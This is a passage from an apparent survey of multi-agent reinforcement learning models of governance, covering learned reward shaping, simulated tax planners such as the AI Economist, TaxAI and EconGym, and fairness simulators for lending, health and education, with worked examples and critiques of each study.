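Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, replace the agents' rewards altogether. Five agents play Harvest, and a program scores each complete episode by a social measure, such as total harvest or equality. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to every combination of observation and action, so that the rewards add up to more in better episodes. If they add up to *x* in one episode and *y* in another, the network's estimated probability that the first is better is

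*eˣ* ÷ (*eˣ* + *eʸ*)

For sums of 12 and 10, this is about 88%. Training adjusts the network until its estimates fit the actual ranking, while the agents learn from the rewards it predicts.

Agents trained on ordinary apple rewards with PPO, a common learning method, stripped the field and never recovered, while those trained on predicted rewards learned to cooperate. In one version, the network gave a lower reward for eating an isolated apple, although nobody had programmed this. Another version, which learned from each agent's experience separately, rewarded isolated apples no differently from others but regulated behaviour about equally well. When the score was total harvest alone, equality gradually declined in this second version. When the score was total harvest multiplied by equality, equality was high in both versions by the end of training.

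PPO may be an unusually weak baseline. Caftory and colleagues also trained agents on ordinary rewards with DQN, an older method, and these agents eventually recovered, as did those in the experiments by Perolat and colleagues. Agents in Harvest, the paper's only test environment, can therefore avoid a lasting tragedy of the commons without predicted rewards. The main advantage of predicted rewards is that a researcher can aim for a different social outcome by changing the score.

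As a model of government, however, the method assumes that a government can replace people's own goals. A fishery regulator cannot do this, though it can change what a catch costs. Hughes and colleagues' objection to shared rewards also applies, because the method does not explain why selfish individuals would act for the group. Caftory and colleagues themselves warn that similar techniques could be used to manipulate people on digital platforms.

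### When enforcement is free and never fails

These experiments differ in how much of the work of enforcement they leave to the agents.

| Addition | Who enforces | Costs and errors | Can agents refuse or change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sanctions | Any agent | Firing takes time, and agents can punish useful behaviour | They cannot opt out, but the norm can shift |
| Taboos | Any agent, for a reward | Each hit costs 20, and agents can hit the innocent | No |
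| Contracts with transfers | The program | Free and without error | Any agent can veto a contract, but not leave it later |
| Mediator choosing leaders | The mediator | No charge for its work, but it can choose badly while learning | No way to do so is described |
| Rawlsian agents | Each agent, on itself | Free, with full knowledge of others' well-being | No |
| Predicted reward | The training program | Free for the agents, but predictions can be wrong | No |

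Only the contracts need the agents' consent, and the agents choose only one number in a text the researchers wrote. Some communities of language-model agents, by contrast, write their own laws.

Models with perfect, effortless enforcement can be criticised for leaving out the hard part of an institution, in which someone has to notice an offence, prove it and collect the fine. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their model cannot break a contract, since the program changes their rewards automatically. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* likewise concedes that binding agreements covering every eventuality "trivialize trust".

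Some of these problems are easy to add to the contribution game. Suppose an inspector fines non-payers with probability *p* and wrongly fines payers with probability *q*. The fine must now exceed 0.6 ÷ (*p* − *q*). With perfect inspection this is 0.6, but if the inspector catches half of the non-payers and wrongly fines a tenth of the payers, it is 1.5. If payers and non-payers are equally likely to be fined, no fine is large enough. Inspection also has to be paid for, and full cooperation is worth only 5 to the whole group. Finally, *q* may be higher for one family than another, so its members pay more fines for the same behaviour.

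One reason to assume perfect enforcement is that researchers have to isolate one part of an institution to identify its effect. Köster and colleagues could attribute the difference in poisoning to the additional taboo because nothing else in the rules differed. If they had also added corrupt guards and a court, they could not have told which change mattered. Perfect enforcement can also show that a problem has a cause other than evasion or corruption. Standard learners failed to make good use of contracts in Clean Up even though nobody could evade them, and a proposer can take the whole gain without any corruption.

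This is a good defence of the experiments, but it limits what we can conclude from them. They can show what a contract does when someone always enforces it, but its effects may be very different when someone enforces it only half the time. The sensible next step is to drop one assumption at a time. Vinitsky and colleagues did this when they removed the public record. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, drops the assumption that whoever pays for good behaviour already knows which payments work. The payer first experiments with payments to a single learning agent, then uses the results to steer it. For contracts in Clean Up, the equivalent would be an inspector who has to go to the river to check it and sometimes makes mistakes.

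## Simulated economies with a learning government

In the experiments with norms and contracts, researchers chose most of the rules and studied how agents behaved under them. Several simulated economies add a planner, an agent that learns which rules to set for the others. The best known is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), in which workers earn money on a grid while a planner learns to tax them.

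### Workers who gather, trade and build

Four or ten workers move around a map with patches of wood and stone. They can sell these materials to one another for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. The program pays 10 to 30 coins for a house, depending on the worker's building skill. Every action also costs labour: 0.21 for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. If a worker holds *C* coins and has done *L* labour so far, its utility is

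(*C*⁰·⁷⁷ − 1) ÷ 0.77 − *L*

and its reward at each step is the change in this number. A 30-coin house adds about 18 to the utility of a penniless worker, before labour, but only about 6 to that of a worker with 1,000 coins. The richer a worker gets, the less reason it has to keep building, particularly if a tax takes part of the payment.

Workers with little building skill learn to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled worker learns to buy materials and build, although nobody assigns these jobs.

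An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points from 0 to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. Each rate applies only to the part of a worker's income that falls within its bracket. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner can see incomes, belongings and market prices, but not skills.

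### What the planner maximises

In the best-known version, the planner's objective at any moment is equality × productivity, where

equality = 1 − (*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)) × Gini index

Productivity is the sum of all workers' coins, and *n* is the number of workers. The factor *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) makes equality exactly 0 when one worker owns everything. Applied to the four fishers from families A and B, the formula gives:

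| | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 5, 5, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Equality | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Productivity | 16 | 16 |
| Planner's objective | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| Gap between family averages | 0 | 2 |

The planner's objective is a quarter higher under the second allocation, although that allocation puts both members of family A ahead of both members of family B. It would still be higher if the total catch fell from 16 to 13 and was shared in the same proportions. Zheng and colleagues also use a second objective, which adds up the workers' utilities and gives more weight to those with low incomes. Leaving labour aside, this objective also favours the second allocation, rising from 1.65 to 2.27.

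An income tax could not directly create this gap between groups. Every worker faces the same schedule and gets the same share of the revenue, so two fishers who each earn 6 crates keep the same amount. The gap would have to come from changes in how people work and trade, or from a policy tool that treats people differently. But the planner has no incentive to avoid it, because neither objective includes information about groups. Some of the maps split ten workers between a region with wood and stone and a region with only stone. Zheng and colleagues could easily have calculated a regional gap there, but they compare taxes by measures taken across all individuals.

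### Two learners who keep moving each other's target

The problem consists of two nested loops. The outer loop searches for the best tax schedule, and the inner loop finds how workers behave under a given schedule. Letting the workers finish learning under each of 1.8 billion schedules is impossible, so Zheng and colleagues train both sides at once:

1. The program runs 30 copies of the economy for 200 steps, or two tax years.
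2. At every step, each worker chooses an action. All workers use one neural network, but each feeds it its own skill, belongings and surroundings.
3. On the first step of a tax year, the planner's network chooses the seven rates.
4. On the last step, the program collects and redistributes the tax, and the rewards reflect the result.
5. The program makes 40 small updates to the workers' network and four to the planner's, using the learning method PPO.
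6. It returns to the first step with the updated networks.

Training the planner and workers together is unstable because each side learns from behaviour that the other is about to change. Suppose the planner tries a 90% tax rate on workers who have adapted to 20%. They keep building at first, so revenue jumps and the planner learns to favour high rates. By the time the workers learn that building no longer pays, the planner already favours those rates. Training can also fail much earlier, because an unskilled beginner spends labour on many actions that earn nothing and may learn to stand still.

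Zheng and colleagues stabilised training by introducing labour costs and taxes gradually. In the first phase, the workers train without taxes for 50 million steps according to the paper's text, or 25 million according to its list of settings. Labour costs start low and rise during this phase. The second phase lasts a billion steps. Tax rates are initially capped at 10%, and the cap rises over 27 million steps. The planner also gets a bonus for varying its choices, which keeps its rates close to random at first, so the workers learn to respond to many tax schedules before the planner starts to optimise.

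Staged training seems to matter in other economies too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes one with 100 workers, ten firms and a government, where independent learners found no interesting behaviour without staged training. When training was staged, a version of that economy that included exports settled into several quite different stable outcomes. The tax policy a researcher reports for such an economy may therefore depend on which outcome the training reached.

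### Results against three other tax systems

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with a free market, a schedule adapted from the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula sets the marginal rate at income *z* to

(1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the weight society gives to people earning more than *z*, *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out above *z*, and *e* is the elasticity, or how strongly income responds to taxation. If 1 − *G* is 0.8 and *a* is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

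The first test of the method used a simple economy where 100 workers each choose their hours once, the situation the formula was designed for. The planner learned nearly the same schedule as the formula's, and the small difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training works.

In the gathering and building economy, the learned taxes did better than Saez's formula. With four workers, equality × productivity was 12% higher and the weighted sum of utilities 8% higher. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The US-style schedule often scored higher than Saez's formula on equality × productivity but always scored lower on the weighted sum, so the ranking of the two depends on the objective.

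The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else, which explains much of why it performed worse. When the tax on the second-highest bracket rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest workers earn less, although their own incomes never reach that bracket. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the better value in the comparison, which makes their result more convincing.

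With four workers, the learned schedule charged its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on either side. High earners reduced their tax by moving income between years. If the rate were 50% between 39 and 160 coins and zero elsewhere, a worker who earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay 121 in total, while one who earned 20 and then 300 would pay only 60.5. The workers did not do this under the US-style schedule, where rates rise with income and concentrating it in one year increases the total tax.

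The gains may be smaller for other workers, because the planner was trained and evaluated on the same four or ten workers with the same fixed skills. Zheng and colleagues also say that the economy is too complex to explain the tax rates intuitively, which would make them hard for a finance minister to defend. Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because it depends on the chosen objective and on how the workers' available actions let them respond.

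### TaxAI: households that save

*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with the Bewley–Aiyagari model, which economists commonly use to study wealth inequality. Households have unpredictable earnings, cannot borrow, and choose how much to work and what share of their money to save. One firm represents all businesses, and a financial intermediary invests the savings. The government chooses five numbers: the level and steepness of an income tax, the level and steepness of a wealth tax, and public spending as a share of output.

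The simulator takes its starting distribution of wealth from a 2022 US household survey. It handles up to 10,000 households, compared with ten workers in the AI Economist, but only two of the seven multi-agent learning methods produced a result with 10,000 households.

The government can pursue economic growth, equality, total welfare or a mixture, and the choice affects how households fare. In one experiment with 100 households and a government that maximised growth, the richest tenth ended with an average utility of 8.7 per year. The average was −25.6 for the poorest half and −24.1 for the households in between. The richest tenth consumed about 190 times as much per household as the poorest half. Mi and colleagues note that this government achieved growth at the expense of welfare.

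When the government maximised welfare, the economy without taxes lasted one year on average, while two of the learning methods reached the maximum of 300. These figures measure how long the simulated economy stayed within limits that the programmers chose, so they are weaker evidence for taxation than they might suggest. The program ends an episode when inequality passes a threshold, when output no longer covers consumption, or when a household runs out of money.

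Mi and colleagues also report that households learned to pay less tax by working and consuming less than households following other strategies. The paper calls this both "tax evasion" and "tax avoidance". The second term is more accurate, because the households had no way to conceal income.

### EconGym: several authorities at once

*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides 11 types of role: two kinds of household, three public authorities, two kinds of bank and four kinds of firm. Users combine these roles into tasks, and the paper lists 25, including pension reform, inflation control and monopoly pricing. Users can control each role with a learning algorithm, a language model, a formula from economics or a record of real policy.

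In one task, a pension authority sets the retirement age, contributions and payments for an ageing population. Setting the retirement age at 70 instead of 60 kept the fund solvent 15 years longer but lowered welfare. An authority trained by reinforcement learning kept the fund going for 165 years, nearly a century longer than the policy based on real data did.

Other tasks combine a tax authority, a pension authority and a central bank. The table shows some of the results. A dash means the task did not include that authority. PPO and DDPG are learning algorithms.

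| Taxes | Pensions | Central bank | Years | GDP (billions) | Welfare (millions) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | PPO | 5 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 7 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Saez formula | DDPG | DDPG | 79 | 26.3 | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Saez formula | DDPG | Language model | 78 | 30.6 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Real data | – | Real data | 73 | 23.3 | 1.26 | 0.36 |

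Mi and colleagues conclude that learning guided by classical economic methods works best in complex settings. The hybrids produced the highest GDP and the lowest inequality here, but the policies taken from real data scored slightly better on welfare, although Mi and colleagues claim that the hybrids scored highest. The all-learning government used PPO and the hybrids used DDPG, so part of the difference between them may come from the algorithm and not from Saez's formula.

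The economy did worst of all the combinations in that experiment when all three authorities followed established formulas that economists had designed separately. Replacing only the pension formula with a learning agent gave the best overall result. Public bodies can evidently interfere with each other even when each follows a sensible rule, which researchers cannot observe in an environment with a single planner.

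### Wood, stone and survey data

Mi and colleagues argue in *EconGym* that collecting wood and stone is far from real economic life, and that policies learned this way transfer poorly. They do not test the transfer, but they are surely right about the tax rates themselves. A rate that suits four workers on a grid gives a government no basis for taxing nurses or landlords. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that their results are not ready for use as policy.

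The objection is weaker against the experiment's result about economic theory. Saez's formula comes from a model without trade. Showing that trade between taxpayers can make the formula's rates too high requires only an economy with trade and workers who differ in skill and dislike effort, and a simulated economy of wood and stone has all of these. Its simplicity also makes it possible to trace the effect through prices to the poorest workers.

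Calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers to match real data, makes these simulations more realistic. Zheng and colleagues set their workers' skills so that the income distribution roughly resembled that of the United States in 2018. TaxAI goes further by basing households' starting wealth on survey data. This makes the initial distribution of wealth realistic, but it does not show that the simulated households respond to taxes as real people do.

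A follow-up experiment in TaxAI shows how large the remaining error could be. Rawat reports that a learning government raised GDP per person to four times the level under Saez's formula and achieved a nineteenfold improvement over the 2022 US federal income tax schedule. It is hard to believe that new tax rates could do this in the United States. More likely, the model is wrong about how households or firms respond, even though it starts from real data.

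EconGym's households copy behaviour in the 2022 survey, and their consumption, work and wealth match the survey more closely as the number of households grows. Because they learned from the same survey, this comparison mainly tests how well they copy. The economist Robert Lucas argued that behaviour recorded under one policy is a poor guide to behaviour under another. Learning agents are supposed to avoid this problem, but copying brings it back. If the retirement age rises to 70, a household that copies people from 2022 does not make a new savings plan. The 165-year pension fund result therefore assumes that people never adapt in this way.

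A better test would simulate a real tax reform and compare the predicted changes in work and saving with the actual changes. Experiments with human participants can test some of the same responses on a small scale.

### Arbitrary rule and restricted votes

Some researchers have kept the AI Economist's workers and changed how the planner governs. Dizaji's *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes* models arbitrary rule with a planner that taxes everyone but returns money only to workers whose last income was above a threshold of 70% to 80% of the average. If two of the five workers qualify, each receives half of the revenue, plus or minus a random amount up to 60% of that half. If all five qualify, they receive equal shares.

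Dizaji tried this on two maps. On one, each material lay in isolated bands, representing the scattered villages of an arid country. In three of four runs, incomes and tax revenue eventually fell to zero. On the other map, where materials were spread evenly, production stayed higher, the worst-off worker did better, and lasting differences between rich and poor appeared. Equality was higher on the banded map, largely because everyone there had become poor.

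Dizaji relates this to a theory that Iran's dry landscape favoured arbitrary states. The experiment supports the theory only weakly, because it has just one run for each combination of settings. All the runs also used arbitrary redistribution, so they cannot show whether the banded economy would have collapsed under equal redistribution as well.

Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, lets workers vote on which materials tax revenue should replenish. Three experts and three novices rank wood, stone and iron. In the "libertarian" system, each worker directs its own taxes. In the "utilitarian" system, the planner decides. In an intermediate system, the planner adds up the workers' rankings. Further versions of the intermediate system count everybody's vote, the votes of a random half, or only those of the richest half. In Ostrom's terms,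 these versions differ in their aggregation rule, which determines whose agreement a decision needs.

Dizaji ran the three main systems with reinforcement learning and again with language-model agents, where another language model acted as the government. The results differed:

- With reinforcement learning, workers built the most houses relative to trading them or trading skills in the middle system. Production, equality and the worst-off worker's income were highest when the planner decided.
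- With language-model agents, building seemed to be highest under the utilitarian system if the government cared about equality, and under the libertarian system if it cared about production.

These results are weak evidence about democracy, because each setting again had a single run and Dizaji acknowledges that the reinforcement learning may have been too short to converge. The two methods also measured somewhat different things, one a ratio and the other the amount of each activity. Still, the disagreement shows that a finding about a form of government may depend on the kind of agent used, which is a good reason to try both.

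### Margin Play: public bodies with conflicting mandates

*Margin Play* (Leitão Filho, Lima and colleagues, 2026) applies multi-agent learning to a current dispute over oil drilling off the northern coast of Brazil. The six agents are the federal government, the government of the poor state of Maranhão, the oil regulator, the environmental agency, the oil company Petrobras and the local communities. Each episode covers 30 years in two-year steps. Each agent has its own powers and reward. For example, the environmental agency chooses how strictly to inspect and loses reward mainly when environmental damage grows, while Petrobras chooses how much to invest and is rewarded for profit.

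The state government's reward includes a term for visible results, which represents the pressure of the electoral cycle. This term has a weight of 0.20, twice the weight on the change in regional welfare. Of the economies in this section, this one comes closest to modelling a politician's incentive to look good before an election.

| Scenario | Welfare in Maranhão | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|
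| Low oil price and output | 1.681 | 0.053 |
| Reference | 1.676 | 0.076 |
| High oil price and output | 1.687 | 0.152 |
| No law reserving royalties for health and education | 1.787 | 0.054 |
| Six reforms together | 1.969 | 0.048 |

Welfare hardly changes with the price and quantity of oil, but rises by 17.5% with the six reforms. Leitão Filho and colleagues conclude that how the state governs the oil matters more than the oil itself. This is true within the model, but much of the result is built into its assumptions. The reforms include more mature drilling operations, which Leitão Filho and colleagues credit for the lower environmental damage, and a much higher starting value for "institutional capital", a number representing good administration. The reforms also include a steadier and slowly rising oil price, which a Brazilian government cannot set by law.

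Because all six changes happen together, nobody can tell which ones helped, and one may have done harm. The package earmarks more public revenue, yet dropping the existing law that earmarks royalties raised welfare by 6.6% in the model. Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that single reforms often fail because the problems are connected. That is a reason to test the whole package, but removing one reform at a time would have shown how the parts contribute.

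The Brazilian laws and financial data make the setting recognisable, but they cannot determine how much weight an environmental agency gives to damage compared with political pressure. The researchers had to choose such weights themselves.

### What these governments cannot do

The table checks each economy for four ordinary features of government.

| Economy | Elections | Legislature | Hidden income | Officials' own aims |
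|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | None | None | Impossible, but workers can shift income between years | None |
| TaxAI | None | None | Impossible, but households can work or consume less | None |
| EconGym | None | None; the authorities set policy separately | No such action for households | None; authorities have public goals |
| Arbitrary rule | None | None | None described | None; a fixed formula favours richer workers |
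| Votes on materials | Workers rank materials, but cannot replace the planner | None | None described | None |
| Margin Play | A reward term, but no voters | None; each body uses its own powers | No such action for the oil company | Separate mandates, and the state's wish for visible results |

These governments cannot lose office and do not have to persuade anyone before changing a tax. The AI Economist's planner can raise a rate from 0 to 100% at once, whereas a real government would have to bargain over the change, and the workers who lose from it could organise against it.

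Leaving out tax evasion probably makes high rates look better than they are. A worker who hid 20 coins from a 50% tax would save 10. If inspectors caught one in ten workers who did this, the fine on top of the tax would have to exceed 90 coins to make hiding unprofitable on average. With a smaller fine, the middle brackets that the AI Economist's planner taxed most heavily would bring in less than in the simulation, and honest workers would pay more than dishonest ones with the same income.

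Officials' own aims would be easy to add, since the planner's reward is a short formula. Dizaji suggests a planner whose objective covers only some of the agents. In the fishing village, a planner that applied equality × productivity to family A alone would give the allocation (6, 2, 6, 2) a score of 4 and (5, 5, 3, 3) a score of 10. It would choose the second, as the impartial planner does, so an observer could not tell the two planners apart from that choice.

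## Loans, hospitals and universities as environments

Banks, hospitals and universities decide about people one at a time, whereas an income tax treats people with the same income alike. Researchers say they simulate these services over many periods mainly because a decision rule that looks fair today can leave a group worse off later, and because a person's outcome often depends on several decision-makers in turn.

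### How a fair lending rule can do harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, demonstrated the first problem with a model of a single round of lending. Each applicant has a credit score, and applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default, while an applicant whom the bank refuses keeps the same score. The average change in a group's score is

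Σ (share of the group with score *x*) × (share of them who get a loan) × (expected change for a borrower with score *x*)

where the sum runs over all scores.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, so the bank breaks even on applicants who repay with probability 80%. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 100, so a borrower's score rises on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The disadvantaged group, A, has 100 applicants, of whom 20 repay with probability 90%, 30 with 70% and 50 with 40%. Group B has 900 applicants, of whom 720 repay with probability 95% and 180 with 40%. The table shows what happens to group A if the bank maximises its profit under each rule.

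| Lending rule | Applicants in A who get a loan | Average change in A's score |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20% | +7.0 |
| Equal lending rates | 80% | −3.5 |
| Equal lending rates, if B had only 100 applicants | 50% | +8.5 |
| Equal lending rates among those who would repay | 86% | −5.9 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank doesn't lend to 30 people in group A who would, on average, gain from a loan. Requiring equal lending rates gets them loans. But above a rate of 50%, each additional loan in group A loses the bank 2 and allows nine more in group B, which earn 6.75 in total. The bank therefore raises the common rate to 80%, lending to 30 people in group A who have a 40% chance of repaying and who lose 40 points on average. If the groups were the same size, each additional loan in group A would allow only one more in group B, and the bank would stop at 50%, the best possible rate for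 group A.

The last row shows a rule called equality of opportunity, which does even more damage in this example. But Liu and colleagues prove that neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equality of opportunity can also lead the bank to lend less to group A than it would without any fairness rule.

In this model, a bank that only seeks profit never lowers a group's average score. This result depends on the assumption that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does, which is plausible because a bank can lose the amount it lent but gain only the interest. Refusal does not lower an applicant's score in the model, so the harm of wrongly refusing people appears only as a growing gap between the groups. If the bank underestimates how often group A repays, it lends to too few of its members, and fairness rules are more likely to help.

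Borrowers' responses can also favour the fairer rule. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy is better for both the bank and the borrowers after scores have changed. Lending to people at the margin can pay off later. Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, so the first loan earns the bank nothing on average. If the applicant repays and the chance rises to 85%, the next loan earns an expected 0.25, where a repaid loan earns 1. If the applicant defaults, the bank can refuse the next application at no cost.

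Valdrighi and colleagues assume that fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group and that repaying makes borrowers more creditworthy. They prove that for any policy giving fairness very little or no weight, some fairer policy does at least as well for both sides in the second round, and better for one of them. In their tests on US credit scores for white and Black borrowers, fairer policies also outperformed those with very small fairness weights. The comparison covers only the second round, so it excludes what the bank lost on the first loans.

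They also found that a bank can appear to benefit while its borrowers become worse off. If researchers judge the bank by the accuracy of its decisions, defaults can improve its result, because people with very poor prospects are easier to classify. A simulation of lending should therefore report changes in borrowers' scores as well as the bank's results and the gap between groups.

### Simulators with one decision-maker

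ML-fairness-gym is a set of environments for studying such long-term effects. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a learning agent in each environment interacts with a simulated population over time, and the first version mainly recreated models from earlier papers. Lazri and colleagues name two predecessors of their simulators. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) built lending and attention-allocation environments, and Atwood and colleagues (2019) studied infectious disease.

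In attention allocation, the agent decides where to send a limited number of inspectors or patrols. Suppose two police districts have the same number of offences, but one starts with six of the ten officers. If each officer records one offence a day, they will record six there and four in the other district. An agent that allocates officers based on these records may send even more to the first district, which makes the apparent difference larger.

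The disease environments model the allocation of treatment within a social network. Treating people with many contacts can also protect others, so the allocation that prevents the most illness may give few treatments to a poorly connected group. A researcher can study that conflict with a single decision-maker, as Liu and colleagues could study lending with a single bank.

In a simulator with only one agent, however, every other organisation is part of the environment. Suppose people must pass three stages to get treatment, and 90% of group A and 80% of group B pass each one. About 73% of A and 51% of B receive treatment. If a fairness rule raises B's pass rate at the first stage to 90%, a simulator that covers only that stage would show no gap between the groups, but only about 58% of B would receive treatment.

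This is a good argument for simulating several stages, but not necessarily for using several learning agents. One agent could control all three stages, or the programmer could supply fixed rules for two of them. Separate agents matter when the decision-makers have different information or aims, or respond to one another. For instance, an insurer may raise its premiums if a hospital admits more patients.

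### Multi-Agent Fair Environments

Lazri and colleagues created Multi-Agent Fair Environments, or MAFEs, to simulate several decision-makers who serve a population. A MAFE has the agents, states, actions, observations, transition function and discount factor of a partially observable Markov game, along with a reward component function and a fairness component function for each agent.

These two functions return lists of counts or totals, whereas an ordinary environment would return a finished reward. A hospital's reward components might be the number of deaths and the population size. A planner's fairness components might be the same two numbers for each region. The researcher can then change the fairness measure without rewriting the environment.

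Each agent observes a table with one row per person, and different agents see different columns. For example, an employer can see a worker's university grades, but the university cannot see them when the person applies. The order of the rows must not affect the decisions, so shuffling a list of patients must leave each patient's score unchanged. This prevents a learned policy from favouring whoever comes first in the list, a risk that the error in Clean Up showed.

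The 2026 version of the paper includes three environments:

| | Loans | Health | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Admissions, payment of funds, debt management | Insurer, hospital, central planner | Admissions, university budget, employer, central planner |
| People's states | Applying, waiting for money, repaying | Healthy, ill, dead | Outside the system, at university, at work |
| Rewards | Bank profit, approval rate, fewer defaults | Insurance profit, insured rate, fewer deaths | Employer profit, admission rate, graduation rate |
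| Gaps between groups | Approvals, waiting times, defaults | Deaths, insurance | Admissions, graduation, salaries |
| Groups | Two demographic groups | Four regions | Minority and majority |

#### Loans

At each step, some people apply for loans. The admissions agent sets either one threshold for everyone or a separate one for each group, and a statistical model estimates whether each applicant qualifies. Those who qualify join a queue. The bank can pay out only a fixed number of loans per step, so the payment agent's ordering of the queue determines who waits longest.

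Borrowers then repay in instalments. For a balance *B*, an interest rate *r* per step and *k* steps left, the instalment is

*rB* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵏ)

A balance of $1,000 at 1% over 12 steps requires payments of about $89 per step. The debt agent can reduce this payment by a percentage, again for everyone or by group. Borrowers default if they fall more than 10% behind for at least two consecutive steps. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 100 points, and defaulting lowers it by 100. In either case, the borrower can then apply again.

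The population comes from the records of LendingClub, a company that connected borrowers with private investors. An episode lasts up to 400 steps and ends early if the bank goes bankrupt.

#### Health

Everyone starts healthy. Every six steps, the insurer offers each person a premium, and the planner divides its budget between insurance subsidies, public health, hospital construction and savings. It also decides how much of each kind of spending goes to each region. People who fall ill join a queue for hospital beds, which the hospital agent reorders at every step. The sick eventually recover or die, and new people replace the dead.

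New construction costs 30 million plus 1 million per bed, so two ten-bed projects cost 80 million, while one twenty-bed project costs 50 million. Waiting to build the larger project saves money, but more patients may die in the meantime, so the planner has to learn when to build as well as where.

#### Education

University applicants come from a general population. The admissions agent ranks them, and the university admits people from the top of the list until it runs out of seats. Everyone else goes straight to work. Students are more likely to leave if they have low grades or pay high tuition, and the time they spend at university determines their degree.

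The budget agent divides the university's money between buildings, staff pay, scholarships, mentoring for minority students and savings. The employer agent sets a salary for every worker, and the planner funds children's schooling, the university and diversity incentives for employers. After a fixed number of steps, people return to the general population and can enter the system again. The initial populations for health and education come from US survey responses collected between 2014 and 2016.

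### One objective for all the agents

In the experiments, all agents in an environment maximise the same sum:

(weighted rewards) − (weighted gaps between groups)

Suppose a bank weights each term equally and scales its profit to between 0 and 1. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Selective lending | Approving everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
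| Default rate | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Approval gap | −0.10 | 0 |
| Waiting-time gap | 0 | 0 |
| Default gap | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Total | 0.83 | 1.04 |

Approving everyone scores highest, although profit falls, defaults quadruple and the gap in defaults grows. The weights therefore reflect a view about what a bank is for, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones.

Lazri and colleagues train the agents with a version of the cross-entropy method, which keeps the policies that do best and searches near them:

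1. The program sets an average and a variance for every weight in the agents' neural networks.
2. It draws a random set of weights for all the agents from these distributions.
3. The agents act for a whole episode, and the program calculates the shared objective.
4. It repeats the previous two steps until it has run 100 episodes.
5. It selects the best 20% of the sets of weights and uses them to update the averages and variances.
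6. It returns to step 2. After 40 rounds, the averages become the final weights.

The method only needs a score for the whole episode, so it can use an overall death rate without dividing it into rewards for single steps. In the full loan environment, it did significantly better than adapted versions of two standard methods, MAPPO and MADDPG. Part of the difference may come from a less suitable training signal, because MAPPO and MADDPG received a combined reward at every step, while the fairness measures cover whole episodes. All three methods learned steadily in a simplified loan environment that reduced each person's path to a single decision.

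These environments are slow to run. One step of the loan simulation takes about 0.13 seconds, and one training run takes two to three days. At this speed, a billion steps would take about four years, compared with under three hours for Coins in SocialJax.

### What the experiments found

Lazri and colleagues first tested single interventions while everything else followed fixed rules, and repeated each comparison with five random seeds. Hospital beds, universal insurance and unlimited public health spending reduced deaths. Reducing loan instalments by 20% improved borrowers' qualification scores. Scholarships, mentoring and unlimited spending on schools raised graduation rates, and unlimited diversity incentives made workers from disadvantaged groups more valuable to employers. These tests show that the agents' actions can affect the outcomes. Because several interventions had no spending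 limit, the tests do not show which intervention would be the best use of a limited budget.

The next experiment compared three objectives: profit alone, profit with fairness penalties, and a full version that also included rates such as approvals or survival. Agents trained on the full version improved steadily in profit, fairness and these rates. In education, when agents learned only from profit, the combined admission and graduation measures fell at first, then recovered to roughly their starting level. In lending, the rates stayed well below the full version's level when the objective omitted them.

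The differences were smaller in health care. An insurer makes more money when many people buy insurance and few need expensive hospital stays, so pursuing profit also encourages better health. Lazri and colleagues conclude more broadly that overlapping interests can lead to cooperation. That may be true, but this experiment gave the insurer, hospital and planner identical objectives, so they had no conflicting interests to overcome.

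They also varied the weight on fairness and found only a slight trade-off with the other rewards, except when fairness had much more weight than everything else. The size of the trade-off depends on the simulated disparities and on what the interventions can achieve.

#### Why salaries fell and then rose

In the education environment, the employer first learned to lower average salaries, but midway through training they began to rise steadily. Lazri and colleagues attribute this to the other agents, who spent more on schools, student support and diversity incentives. Better education made higher salaries worthwhile, and the incentives directly raised the pay of minority workers.

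The formula for an employer's profit supports only part of this explanation. With the published settings, a worker brings in

0.1 + 1.2 × (salary + diversity incentive) − *q* × salary²

where *q* falls as the worker's education improves. The most profitable salary is 0.6 ÷ *q*. If better grades reduce *q* from 1.5 to 1.2, it rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The diversity incentive does not appear in this result, so an employer that only wants profit would keep the incentive and pay the same salary.

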